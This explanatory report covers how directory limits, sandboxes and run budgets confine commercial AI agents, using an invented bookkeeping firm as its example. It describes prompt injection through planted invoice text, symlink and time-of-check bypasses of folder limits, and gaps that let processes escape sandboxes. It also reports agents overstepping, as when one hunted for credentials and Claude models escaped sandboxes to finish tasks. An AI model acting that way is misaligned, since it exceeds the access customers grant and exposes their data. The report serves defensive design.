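# Directory limits and run budgets for commercial AI agents

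## What an agent run is and what the two limits are for

An AI agent is a language model that a program calls in a loop and that acts through tools, such as a command shell, a file editor or a web client. Businesses use agents to write software, search archives and keep accounts. The vendor is the company that supplies the model or the finished agent. Two large vendors are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, and OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex. The customer is the business that uses the agent and is bound by the vendor's terms.

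Customers often restrict an agent in two ways. A directory limit confines the agent's file access to a folder the customer names. A run budget stops the agent once it has used a set amount of money, time, steps or tokens. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and vendors usually charge by the token.

This report uses an invented bookkeeping firm as its example throughout. The firm keeps all its clients' papers on one computer, with a folder for each client. It tells its agent to reconcile one client's invoices against the bank statement, names /work/client-a as the folder to work in, and sets a budget of $20 per run. The computer also holds a file with the password to the firm's bank portal. The job doesn't require that file or the other clients' folders.

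### How a run proceeds

A run is one execution of an agent from its instruction to its stop, including any sub-agents, which are further agents that the first one starts to handle part of the task. Around the model sits the harness, the program that carries out the model's requests and applies the limits. The model itself produces only text. When people say that an agent "opened a file", the model wrote a structured request to open it, called a tool call, and the harness did the opening. In the bookkeeping firm a run goes roughly like this:

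1. The harness assembles a prompt from the firm's instruction, the vendor's standing instructions and a description of each available tool, and sends it to the model.
2. The model replies with a tool call, perhaps a request to list the files in /work/client-a.
3. The harness lists the files and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back. The model now asks for the bank statement, then for the invoices, then for a short script that compares them.
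5. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call, say with a note that two invoices are still unpaid, or until a limit ends the run.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* (version of 21 September 2026) describes this cycle for the company's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents into other software, and Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes it for OpenAI's Codex. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) presents the cycle as an algorithm whose inner loop has a maximum number of steps, so its description of an agent already includes a crude run budget.

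The word "turn" has two meanings. In Anthropic's SDK, a turn is one round trip from model to tool and back, and a customer can cap the number of turns. In Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code and in Bolin's account of Codex, a turn is everything between the user's message and the final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls. A customer who caps turns should check which meaning the product uses. "Step" is a less ambiguous word for a single round trip.

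### Why the agent can reach so much, and why each step costs money

When someone starts the harness, the operating system normally gives it the file access of that person's account, and commands that the harness launches inherit that access. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* (version of 23 November 2026) states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The bookkeeper who starts the agent can open every client's folder and the password file, so the agent can too unless something takes that access away.

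This is mostly deliberate, since an agent that could not read the firm's files or run its programs would be of little use. One exception is the claude.ai chat service. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), code that Claude runs there executes in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files. The article also describes Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs on the user's desktop with access to a folder the user selects. Of Anthropic's products, Cowork is the closest match to the bookkeeping firm's arrangement.

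The cost comes from the loop, because each step requires another call to the model. In Codex, each call carries the whole conversation so far: the instruction and every earlier tool call and result. Bolin concedes that the total data sent therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length. With caching, the vendor's servers can reuse the computation they have already done on the beginning of a prompt, so computing work grows only linearly, as long as that beginning stays exactly the same. A large file that the agent reads at the third step can add to the cost of every later step.

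Without a limit, the loop runs until the model stops calling tools. Anthropic considers that acceptable for a well-defined task but warns that an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time. Its SDK does not limit steps or spending unless the customer sets a limit.

### What each limit restricts

The nominated directory is the only folder where the agent may write and, in stricter set-ups, the only one it may read. The stricter version matters to the bookkeeping firm because a limit on writing alone would stop the agent from altering client B's ledger, but not from reading it or the bank password.

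The run budget is a ceiling on one run, while a spending cap limits what an account, project or user may spend over a period. Ten runs at $20 each can cost the firm $200 without any of them exceeding its budget, and only a spending cap would limit that total.

The directory limit restricts where the agent can act, and the run budget restricts how long it can run and how much it can spend. Neither checks whether the work is correct. For example, an agent can enter a wrong figure in client A's ledger while staying inside the permitted folder and spending only a few cents.

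### Instruction, permission rule and sandbox

The firm has three ways of telling its agent to stay in /work/client-a, and they differ in who enforces them.

The easiest directory limit to set is a sentence in the prompt, such as "Work only in /work/client-a," which only the model applies. Pirch and colleagues, who studied open-source agents that run on users' own machines, point out that later text in the conversation can override security guidance of this kind. The sentence can also be lost when a conversation nears the maximum length the model can take in and the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific early instructions, and advises putting lasting rules in a project file that the harness sends again with every request. This keeps the rule in the model's input, but the model is still the only thing applying it.

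A permission rule determines whether the harness allows a tool call, blocks it, or asks for approval before running it. If a rule blocks access to client B's ledger, the harness will block the model's request every time. Anthropic's documentation on permissions says that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

A sandbox is a boundary around a running program, enforced by something other than that program, usually the operating system. A permission rule is checked before a command starts, but a sandbox can also block actions that the command's text does not reveal. Suppose the model writes a script called compare.py and asks to run it. The firm has a rule that allows Python scripts, so the harness lets it start. Halfway through, the script tries to open a file in /work/client-b. A sandbox that covers reading blocks this, because the operating system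 checks the file access itself. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* (version of 2 June 2026) says that the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests."

OpenAI's *Sandbox* (version of 26 May 2026) separates the technical boundary from the approval policy, which sets when Codex must stop and ask a person. Lecture slides from UT Austin express the same division as two questions, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" Codex also describes its sandbox in the prompt and lists the folders it may write to, presumably so that the model does not waste steps on attempts that will fail. The sandbox enforces its limits even if the model ignores the description.

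In Anthropic's SDK, the harness enforces a dollar budget by tracking spending and ending the run when the budget is reached. Telling the model to "spend no more than $20" would only give it an instruction, which it might not follow.

### Four sources of harm

The main reason to restrict an agent in advance, rather than have a person approve each action, is that people stop checking what they approve. Anthropic reports from its own usage data that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention to each as the number grew. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), prompts fell by 84% in the company's internal use once a sandbox was in place. Both figures come from the vendor and describe mostly technical users, but there is little reason to expect a bookkeeper to read repeated prompts more carefully than a programmer does.

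Anthropic divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. The directory limit and the run budget reduce the possible damage but do almost nothing to make a failure less likely. A model restricted to /work/client-a can still be confused or hijacked, but there is less it can damage. How much the limits help depends on what causes the failure.

Anthropic has published two lists of such causes. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) lists overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model, but leaves out the user. The company's May article lists user misuse (both careless and malicious), model misbehaviour and external attackers. A combination of the lists works better for judging the two limits: an honest mistake, a prompt injection, a model pursuing something nobody asked for, and a customer who intends misuse.

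An honest mistake is a misunderstanding by the model or by the person instructing it. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job might have belonged to someone else. The bookkeeping agent could similarly confuse two clients with similar names, and a directory limit stops it from writing to the wrong client's folder. The run budget is for a different kind of mistake, in which the agent keeps working without making progress. If the agent's script cannot parse the format of a bank statement, the agent may keep rewriting the script, each time with a longer prompt. The budget caps the cost of the run at about $20.

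Prompt injection is text in a file, page or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. This can happen because the harness puts tool results into the same stream of text as the customer's instruction, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. The obvious route into the firm is an invoice, where a supplier, or somebody posing as one, could add an instruction in small type to fetch the bank password and send it to an address. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes independently about these tools, said in August 2026 that he worries about prompt injection more than accidental damage.

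Training reduces the risk of injection but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. A firm that accepts invoices from strangers all year cannot control how often an attacker tries. The directory limit is mainly for this case. If the agent cannot read the password file, an attacker cannot use an injected line to steal the passwords in it. Anthropic insists that neither file limits nor network limits are enough without the other, because an agent with an open connection can still send out whatever it can read. The run budget does little here, since reading a small file and sending it takes only two or three steps.

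When a sandbox enforces the directory limit, it also protects against harmful code that runs without any text having fooled the model. The operating system applies the same boundary to that code, whoever wrote it. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* (version of 26 May 2026) lists malicious software packages and compromised scripts alongside prompt injection.

A model may also pursue something nobody asked for, even without an attacker or a misunderstanding. The mild form is overeagerness. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. The severe form is a model with a goal of its own. Anthropic also reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes nobody thought to block. Suppose the March bank statement is missing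 from client A's folder, and an overeager agent finds the portal password, logs in and downloads the statement. It has completed the task using a credential the firm never gave it. A directory limit that covers reading removes that route, whether the agent's motive is helpfulness or something worse. The run budget would cut short a side project of several hundred steps, but it would not stop a bank login, which takes far fewer.

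The two limits do little to stop a customer who intends misuse. A firm that wants forged invoices can have the agent write them in /work/client-a for well under $20, without breaking either limit. If the scheme needed more room, the firm could give the agent access to the whole disk or raise the budget, because it controls both settings. The vendor has to restrain dishonest customers through its usage policy and whatever checks it runs on its own servers. The limits work somewhat better when the customer is an organisation and the wrongdoer is one of its employees, because an administrator can set the folder and the budget, and the employee has to work within them or find a way round them.

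## How a directory limit is enforced

Suppose the bookkeeping agent has compared client A's invoices with the bank statement, and the model now asks to save the result. The request takes five steps to reach the disk:

1. The model writes a tool call that names the file tool, the path /work/client-a/summary.csv and the text to save.
2. The harness checks the call against its permission rules, which in this case allow it.
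3. The harness runs the file tool, which is ordinary code inside the harness. This code can work out where the path leads and stop if the place lies outside the nominated directory.
4. The file tool asks the kernel to open the file. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the disk, and a program's request to it is a system call. The kernel follows the path folder by folder, checks that the bookkeeper's account may write there, applies any sandbox rules and returns a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file.
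5. The file tool writes through that descriptor, and the kernel stores the data.

The harness can check the request against its rules, the file tool can check the path, and the kernel can check the file when opening it.

The model could also request a shell command that saves the file. The harness then starts a shell as a separate process, the shell may start Python, and Python opens the file. The file tool's check never runs, and the permission rules can check only the text of the command. The kernel's check still applies, because Python also has to make a system call. Pirch and colleagues similarly point out that almost every read of stored data on Unix-like systems goes through one system call, while an agent's tools may each access files in their own way.

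The kernel is also harder to tamper with. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that controls file access runs with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text. An attacker who takes over the text-handling code also controls the access check. The kernel runs with higher privileges than the programs an agent normally starts, so a hijacked script cannot simply rewrite the kernel's rules.

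### The name of a file and the file itself

The simplest directory check allows any path whose text begins with the permitted directory, such as /work/client-a. If the firm keeps an earlier client's papers in /work/client-a-old, the check also lets the agent write there, because that path begins with the same 14 characters. Programmers class this defect as path traversal. The remedy is to split the paths at the slashes and compare whole folder names, so that "client-a" no longer matches "client-a-old".

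Symbolic links cause a harder problem. A symbolic link is a small file that contains the path of another file, and the kernel normally follows it when a program opens it. Suppose an agent limited to /work/client-a opens statement.csv in that directory, but the file is a link to client B's ledger. The requested path is within the limit, yet the kernel opens client B's ledger. The agent may have made the link itself, but a bookkeeper may also have created it years ago for convenience, or it may have arrived in an archive from outside.

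*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes the general defect as a gap between the name a program checks and the object it then uses. It cites a July 2026 disclosure by the security company Wiz, in which six coding assistants wrote through a link in a project folder to a file in the user's home directory. Their approval dialogs showed the link's name, so even an attentive user would have approved a write to the wrong file.

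The program first resolves the path by following every link, then checks whether the location they lead to is allowed. Another process could still replace a folder with a link after the check but before the file is opened, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use defect. To guard against this, the program opens the allowed directory and moves down the resolved path one folder at a time, refusing any link. It then compares the file's inode number, which identifies the file regardless of its name, with the number it approved.

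Hard links need separate treatment because a hard link is a second name for the same file, with nothing to follow and the same inode number under both names. The file system records how many names a file has, and Commey's design requires a person's approval before reading any file with more than one. macOS ignores letter case by default, so a rule that protects a file called .env must also cover .ENV.

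Checks on the text of a shell command are weaker still, because the text need not mention the files, as with compare.py. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) cites a March 2026 bug report that Claude Code checked only the first part of a compound command against its list of forbidden commands. A vendor can fix a bug like that, but parsing a command can't reveal everything a general-purpose interpreter such as Python will do. Permission rules are still useful because they are applied before a command runs, whereas a sandbox usually just makes the forbidden system call fail, perhaps halfway through a job.

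### What the operating system can restrict

On macOS the usual mechanism is Seatbelt, the built-in sandbox. The harness writes a profile, a list of clauses that allow or deny actions such as reading, writing, using the network and starting programs. A profile can deny everything by default and then allow writing in /work/client-a. If several clauses match, the last one applies. Seatbelt compares its clauses with the resolved path, so a symbolic link cannot bypass them, but a hard link can. Programs started by a sandboxed process run under the same profile. Commey notes that Apple has deprecated the command for applying profiles, although deployed agents still rely on it.

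Developers combine several Linux mechanisms to enforce a directory limit. Bubblewrap, an open-source tool, starts a program in a new mount namespace, a private arrangement of the folders that the program can reach. It fills the namespace using bind mounts, each of which makes an existing folder appear at a chosen place, read-only if the customer wants. If the harness mounts only /work/client-a and the system folders, the program finds no /work/client-b, and a symbolic link to client B's ledger fails to open. Child processes start in the same namespace, so they have the same folders.

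Landlock, a part of the Linux kernel, uses rules instead. It lets a program restrict itself without administrator rights. Salaün (2026) describes the procedure in *Landlock*, the kernel's documentation. A launcher first lists the kinds of action that the rules will govern, such as reading files, writing files and creating folders. The kernel will deny these actions unless a rule allows them, but it leaves unlisted kinds unrestricted. The launcher then opens each permitted folder and attaches rights to it. Because the launcher gives the kernel an open folder rather than a path written as text, the similar name of /work/client-a-old makes no difference. Finally, the launcher applies the rules to itself and starts the agent's command.

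Before an ordinary program can apply Landlock rules, it must give up the ability to gain extra privileges by starting certain system programs. Once the rules are in place, the process and its descendants cannot remove them and can only add stricter ones. Processes under Landlock's file rules also cannot mount other folders.

Landlock leaves some gaps in a directory limit. The kernel checks permission to read or write when a program opens a file, not at each later read or write. Any file the launcher opened before applying the rules therefore stays usable if left open, so the launcher should close client B's ledger first. If /work/client-a already contains a hard link to a file outside it, the agent can reach that file under both Landlock and bubblewrap. Landlock also cannot permit a folder while blocking one file inside it. Commey gives this as one reason his design, which protects password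 files even within the nominated directory, would be hard to move from macOS to Linux.

The strength of the limit also depends on the kernel's age. Landlock added rules for TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, in version 4 of its interface, and rules for UDP, a simpler protocol, only in version 10. Salaün recommends that programs apply whatever the running kernel supports and carry on. That is sensible for an ordinary application, since some protection is better than none. But for a customer who depends on the directory limit, the same configuration can give a weaker boundary on a machine with an older kernel, perhaps without any warning.

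Seccomp, another part of the Linux kernel, filters system calls. It can block a particular call or allow it only with certain numbers as arguments. A program passes a path to the kernel as a memory address, and the filter cannot read the text stored there, so seccomp alone cannot tell client A's folder from client B's. Developers use it to remove whole abilities, such as opening network connections. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that in November 2025 OpenAI's Codex combined Landlock for files with seccomp for the network on Linux, and used Seatbelt on macOS. Child processes inherit seccomp filters much as they inherit Landlock rules.

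A sandboxed process passes its restrictions only to the programs it starts. A service that was already running keeps its own permissions, and a sandboxed program that can send it requests may get it to do what the sandbox forbids. Commey lists a disclosed incident of this kind that affected Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. A sandbox therefore has to restrict connections to local services as well as access to files.

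### A formal statement of the limit

Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, trained a model to work through shell commands and had to run a great many of them safely. They state what their sandbox guarantees for each command:

$$\text{writes}(P) \subseteq W \qquad \text{reads}(P) \subseteq W \cup \mathcal{P}_{ro}$$

$$\text{net}(P) = \varnothing \qquad \text{wall}(P) \leq T_{wall}$$

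$P$ is the process that executes the command, together with all its descendants. Inheritance matters because a guarantee about the shell alone would be worthless if a Python process started from it could escape. The harness is not part of $P$, so it can keep calling the model over the internet while the command has no network access.

The first formula requires $P$ to write only within $W$, the working directory. For the bookkeeping firm, $W$ is /work/client-a. Su and Wen enforce this with Landlock, granting $P$ the rights to write, create and remove files only inside $W$.

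The list of granted rights omits truncation, which means cutting a file short or emptying it. Salaün explains in the June 2026 edition that Landlock treats truncation as a separate right, and a program can truncate a file without holding the right to write. The effect of the omission depends on which kinds of action the ruleset governs, which the specification does not state. If the ruleset governs truncation, the agent cannot overwrite existing files in $W$ in the usual way. If it does not, a command could empty a file outside $W$, and the first formula would be false. Salaün advises granting or withholding the two rights together.

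The second formula lets $P$ read $W$ and also $\mathcal{P}_{ro}$, a fixed set of system folders that commands need because Python and its libraries are stored there. Client B's folder and the bank password lie outside both sets, so the command cannot read them. This protection depends on what the administrator puts into $\mathcal{P}_{ro}$. Suppose a tool reports a missing settings file, and the administrator adds the bookkeeper's whole home folder to fix it. The formula still holds, but if the password file is in that folder, the agent can now read it.

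In the third formula, the set of network connections is empty. Su and Wen start the command in a new network namespace, a private set of network interfaces with no link to the outside, so a hijacked command that finds something confidential in client A's papers cannot send it anywhere directly. But the command's output still goes back to the harness and the model, and the formula does not restrict what the agent's other tools do with it.

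The last formula limits how long $P$ may run. A watchdog process stops the command after $T_{wall}$, which was 10 seconds in the experiments. The limit applies to each command separately, so an agent with six steps, as in these experiments, could run commands for up to a minute in total.

The watchdog ends the session, a group of related processes that the launcher created for the command. Commey notes of his own design that a child process can leave such a group by starting its own session. If Su and Wen's watchdog does no more than they describe, a descendant could outlive the deadline. A control group, a Linux feature for managing a set of processes together, would prevent this.

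All four formulas allow a command to delete everything in /work/client-a. Su and Wen therefore filter commands before they reach the sandbox, rejecting any whose text matches patterns for recursive deletion or for programs that copy themselves until the machine stalls. This filter has the weakness of text checks described above, because a script can delete files even if the command that starts it contains no such pattern. The firm would still need a backup of client A's papers. Su and Wen's experiments measure how well the model learns its tasks and do not test the sandbox.

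### Three designs from 2026

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an open-source Linux sandbox that divides the work between the kernel and a supervisor, a separate process that monitors the command. Wang works at Multikernel Technologies, the company that publishes Sandlock. The kernel uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce rules known in advance, such as which folders a command may read. The supervisor makes decisions that depend on what happens while the command runs, such as whether to allow a connection to a particular address. The kernel pauses the system call until the supervisor decides.

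The pause could bring back the time-of-check to time-of-use defect, because a program might change the address after the supervisor has approved it. Sandlock avoids this by having the supervisor copy the address, check the copy and make the connection itself. For the same reason, the supervisor does not base decisions on the text of file paths. Landlock still enforces the folder rules, because it checks the file that the kernel reaches. Sandlock does not run on kernels too old to provide version 6 of Landlock's interface, whereas Salaün advises programs to continue with less protection.

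Sandlock can also hold a command's file changes in a separate layer until the user keeps or discards them. This would help the bookkeeping firm with the deletion problem, since the bookkeeper could review the changes to client A's folder before they take effect.

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of what the sandbox allows and denies, including reads outside the permitted folders and connections to forbidden hosts, and all ten gave the result the policy required. The checks were simple and did not include an attacker trying to get round the rules. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a command's start-up time. Redis, a widely used database server, handled 75,200 write requests per second inside the sandbox and 75,500 outside it, a difference within measurement noise. When two sandboxed programs communicated and the supervisor handled their network messages, a short request and its reply typically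 took 55 microseconds instead of 20. These delays are negligible compared with a call to a language model, which can take seconds. Common programs such as Python and Node ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders.

Unlike Sandlock, which trusts the harness, Commey's macOS prototype, Zero-Trust Agent Cells, assumes that an attacker already controls both the agent and its harness. A Seatbelt profile prevents the agent's process from reading even its own working folder. The process can only send requests to a broker, a separate program that works out which file a request would really touch, decides whether to allow it and carries out the operation itself. If the agent asks to read config.txt and that name is a link to a password file, a person who has to approve the request sees the password file's name. The broker also starts any programs the agent needs, under a Seatbelt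 profile that it generates from the same policy. Commey compared the broker and the profile on 52 combinations of path and access. They agreed on all but three, where he had made them differ on purpose.

Commey tested the design with 74 scripted attacks. A list of permitted tools let 66 succeed. Adding a shell-command sandbox modelled on those in deployed products reduced this to 56. The broker design let two through, both of which sent a disguised secret to an address that the policy allowed.

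The comparison somewhat overstates the broker's advantage. Of the 56 successful attacks, 21 were against the approval system, against the request protocol or from the agent's own process, and the simpler set-up had no defence against these. The 15 attacks on the file system are a fairer test of a directory limit. Eleven succeeded against the list of tools, seven against the list with a sandbox and none against the broker, which held five of the 15 for a person to review. The simpler sandbox did badly partly because it let programs read the whole disk, and partly because it covered only shell commands. The file tool ran outside it, so a write through a symbolic link still succeeded. A customer who relies on a command sandbox should therefore find out what restricts the file tool.

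One experiment tested what happens when a folder is replaced with a link after its path is checked but before it is used. The swap succeeded in all 10 trials with both relevant defences removed, and never with either one in place. However, Commey wrote both the attacks and the defence, used one small Python project, and only approximated the products' sandboxes. He also found eight flaws in his own implementation, seven of which were mismatches between a name and the object it referred to. He introduced those seven while trying to eliminate this kind of defect, so a harness that checks paths as an afterthought probably contains some too.

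The broker adds about 4 milliseconds to a request, most of it spent saving a record that prevents an attacker from replaying old requests. Programs that it starts take 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer. The greater drawback is that some work no longer runs. The prototype completed 43 of 46 single operations but only four of seven complete workflows. One failed workflow was a software build in which one program has to start another, which the prototype forbids. Another had to set up a Python virtual environment, a project's private copy of Python and its libraries. The third used the version-control program Git with a form of its commit command that the prototype deliberately does not support.

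Zhou and colleagues instead build the limit into the programming language. Their system, ELBA, has the model write programs in Haskell, a language in which every value has a type, such as number or text. A type checker examines each program before it runs and rejects it if the types do not fit. ELBA adds a type called Path, whose values are capabilities, meaning that holding one is what gives a program permission. The agent's program receives one Path for the nominated directory and cannot make another from scratch. It can only narrow the one it has, for instance from client A's folder to the bank statement inside it.

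The function that reads files accepts only a Path. If the model writes the location of client B's ledger as ordinary text, the type checker rejects the program before any of it runs. Type checking cannot determine where a symbolic link leads, so the narrowing operation follows links at run time and refuses any result outside the original folder. The read happens after this check, so unless the library checks again, another program could alter the folder in between and still cause the defect that Commey removes by comparing inode numbers.

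Capabilities are more flexible than a sandbox with a fixed list of folders. An agent handling all the firm's clients could start one sub-agent per client and give each a Path for a single folder. Zhou and colleagues also prove that any property the language guarantees for well-typed programs holds for programs that an agent writes. The proof assumes the language's own guarantees hold, and a mistake in the file library would still let an agent access files outside its folder.

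Zhou and colleagues did not measure the file capability separately. On a benchmark of office messaging tasks, where ELBA enforced other policies, the model had to rewrite a rejected program an average of 0.13 times per run. The whole benchmark took about three times as long as with CaMeL, a comparable system that has the model write its program in advance. They attribute this mainly to extra model calls, which would also use up a run budget sooner. The developer also has to build the application in Haskell and supply every function the agent may use. They describe the method as a complement to operating-system sandboxes. A firm that wants to run its existing accounting programs would need such a sandbox anyway.

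### Containers and virtual machines

All the Linux sandboxes described so far run the agent's commands directly on the host computer's kernel. A serious flaw in that kernel could let a command escape. Stronger boundaries put more between the command and the host, and they take longer to start. Wang and Zheng give these approximate times:

| Boundary | What separates the command from the host | Start-up time |
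|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Landlock and seccomp rules | 6 ms |
| Bubblewrap or Firejail | A private arrangement of folders and network | 30 ms |
| Firecracker | A small virtual machine with its own kernel | 100 ms |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | 200 ms |
| Docker without administrator rights | A container built from a prepared image | 300 ms |

Wang and Zheng timed only Sandlock and the ordinary version of Docker in their own benchmarks, so the other figures are rough guides. A slower start does not always mean a stronger boundary. A Docker container has its own files and network but shares the host's kernel, so, like bubblewrap, it is vulnerable to flaws in that kernel. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and a command that compromises this kernel still has to break out of the machine. Wang and Zheng, who developed Sandlock, say that a small virtual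 machine remains the right choice where hostile programs from several customers share one computer.

Start-up time matters most if the harness creates a new container for every command. If each start takes 300 milliseconds, 50 short commands add about 15 seconds, whereas keeping one container for the whole run adds only 300 milliseconds. Somebody also has to prepare and update the image, and Firecracker requires hardware support for virtual machines. In Wang and Zheng's test, Redis reached only about 76% of its normal throughput in Docker, though this would hardly slow an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model.

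The customer still has to decide which folder to make available inside the container or virtual machine. If the customer shares only /work/client-a, the agent cannot follow a link to client B's ledger, because the ledger is not available inside. If the customer shares all of /work to avoid changing the setting for each client, the agent can read every client's papers from inside the virtual machine.

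## What shipped products put inside the boundary

When a vendor offers to keep an agent in one folder, the limit usually applies only to writing. By default, commands inside the Claude Code and Codex sandboxes can read nearly everything the user can. In Claude Code, the customer also has to turn the sandbox on. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, comes closer to what the bookkeeping firm probably has in mind, because on the user's computer its file tools can open only the folders the user connects.

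The table compares the defaults and gives the date of each product's documentation in the heading. It draws on Anthropic's sandboxing guide for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* for Codex on the user's own computer, and Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. For Claude Code, the rows after the first describe the sandbox after the customer turns it on.

| | Claude Code (21 October 2026) | OpenAI Codex, local (7 June 2026) | Claude Cowork (7 October 2026) |
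|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox by default | Off | On | On, in Anthropic's cloud or, for older desktop set-ups, in a virtual machine on the device |
| Writable paths | Working directory, a per-user temporary directory, folders the user adds | Working directory and temporary directories such as /tmp; none in read-only mode | Connected folders and the session's own sandbox |
| Readable paths | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer | On the user's computer, connected folders |
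| Network | No domains until someone or something approves them | Off | Follows the organisation's setting; off by default for Enterprise customers |
| Tools covered | Shell commands and the programs they start | Shell commands and built-in file operations | Shell commands and code; the desktop app checks the file tools separately |
| If the sandbox cannot start | Commands run without it | Linux: a warning at start-up (26 May 2026). macOS: Codex refuses the command (2 July 2026) | Local sessions: code stops, file and web tools continue |

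### What is on at the start

Until the customer turns on Claude Code's sandbox, the only limits are the permission rules and the user's answers to prompts. As Anthropic described it in October 2025, Claude Code prompts the user before it changes a file or runs a command, except for a few commands that Anthropic considers safe. An approved command runs with the user's full access. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* (version of 1 September 2026) warns that Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured.

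Codex has three sandbox modes, which OpenAI defined as follows in May 2026:

- In read-only mode, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- In workspace-write mode, it can edit files and run routine commands inside the workspace, and has to ask before going further. The workspace is the folder where the user started Codex, plus the temporary directories.
- In danger-full-access mode, the sandbox places no limits on files or the network.

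Codex has a separate setting for how often it asks for approval. A customer can combine workspace-write with a policy of never asking, and the agent does what it can inside the boundary. The "full access" option in the Codex app turns off both the sandbox and the approval requests.

Workspace-write is the usual mode for local work, but the bookkeeping firm might not start in it. Codex checks at launch whether the folder is under version control, meaning that a program such as Git records its history. OpenAI recommends workspace-write for version-controlled folders and read-only for others, presumably because version control makes a bad edit easy to undo. Unlike most programming projects, a folder of invoices usually isn't under version control.

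In May, Cowork ran on the user's desktop. By 7 October, sessions ran on Anthropic's servers by default. On the Pro and Max plans, only tasks that users had started on their own device before 6 October still ran locally. Both versions isolate the agent's code automatically.

### What the fall in permission prompts measures

Anthropic reported an 84% fall in permission prompts in its internal use, but it did not say how many users the figure covered, over what period, or how it compared work with and without the sandbox.

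Much of the fall follows from the design. Claude Code's sandbox has two approval modes, both with the same file and network limits. In auto-allow mode, the harness approves most sandboxed commands without asking, while in regular mode every command goes through the normal approval process. The 84% figure presumably reflects auto-allow mode, so customers who choose regular mode or leave the sandbox off should not expect a similar fall.

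The figure measures interruptions and is weak evidence of safety. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "safely" reduces prompts but gives no count of harmful actions before and after. Suppose users see 100 prompts and refuse seven, which is about the refusal rate in Anthropic's other usage data. A sandbox that removes 84 prompts leaves 16. Users can still refuse all seven actions if those prompts are among the 16. If all seven are among the 84 removed, the sandbox has to block the actions instead, and it can't always do so. For example, a command that overwrites client A's invoices stays inside the writable folder, so auto-allow mode could run it without a prompt.

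The figure also doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully, which was the reason for having fewer of them. OpenAI gives the same reason for its own sandbox without publishing a number. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that before Codex had a Windows sandbox, its users had to either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or turn on full access. That supports the claim that a sandbox saves people work, but it doesn't show how many mistakes they catch.

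### Writing is narrow, reading is wide

Both coding agents can write outside the nominated directory, because many programs need somewhere to put temporary files. Codex can write to /tmp, which other software also uses, so the agent may be able to change an export that the firm's accounting program leaves there. Both products also keep some files inside the nominated directory read-only, mainly their own configuration and parts of Git's.

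The boundary depends on where the user starts the agent. If the bookkeeper starts it in /work instead of /work/client-a, the agent can write to every client's folder, and the sandbox is still working as designed. Customers can also add writable folders. The configuration that OpenAI published for its own staff (version of 23 June 2026) allows only the read-only and workspace-write modes, but it adds a general development folder to the writable paths. This is convenient for a programmer who works on several projects at once. For the bookkeeping firm, the equivalent would be adding /work.

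Reading is much less restricted. Wiesen, an engineer at OpenAI, writes that the default mode lets Codex "read files almost anywhere". That goes well beyond the system folders that commands need to run. On Windows, the current sandbox runs commands under separate accounts that Codex creates, and one Windows account normally can't read another's profile folder. OpenAI's engineers wanted the agent to be able to read whatever the user could, so they added a set-up step that gives the sandbox accounts read access to the real user's profile and other common folders.

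Anthropic acknowledges that its default leaves files containing passwords and keys readable. Claude Code has no built-in list of such files to block, so the customer has to name them. Anthropic's October 2025 announcement is more reassuring in one place, where it says that the sandbox ensures Claude can "only access or modify specific directories". Further down, it describes a narrower limit that blocks changes outside the working directory, which matches the October 2026 documentation.

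On the user's computer, Cowork's file tools can open only connected folders. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* (version of 13 July 2026), which covers a version of the desktop app for use with third-party services, adds that the agent can read, create and change files anywhere inside an attached folder. The file tools can therefore write wherever they can read, which makes the customer's choice of folder more important.

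### Tools and connections outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files and for fetching web pages run outside it and follow permission rules instead. This can mislead a customer who blocks reads of client B's folder in the sandbox settings. A Python script can no longer open the ledger in that folder, but the built-in Read tool still can if the permission rules allow it.

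Some helper programs also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. These include hooks, which are commands the customer sets to run automatically at certain points, and local MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers, which give the agent extra tools through a shared standard. If the firm installs an MCP server for its accounting package, the agent can use it to change entries in any database the server can write to, regardless of the directory limit. Claude can also operate applications on the user's real desktop, where the harness asks for permission for each application. Sub-agents, however, use the parent's sandbox settings.

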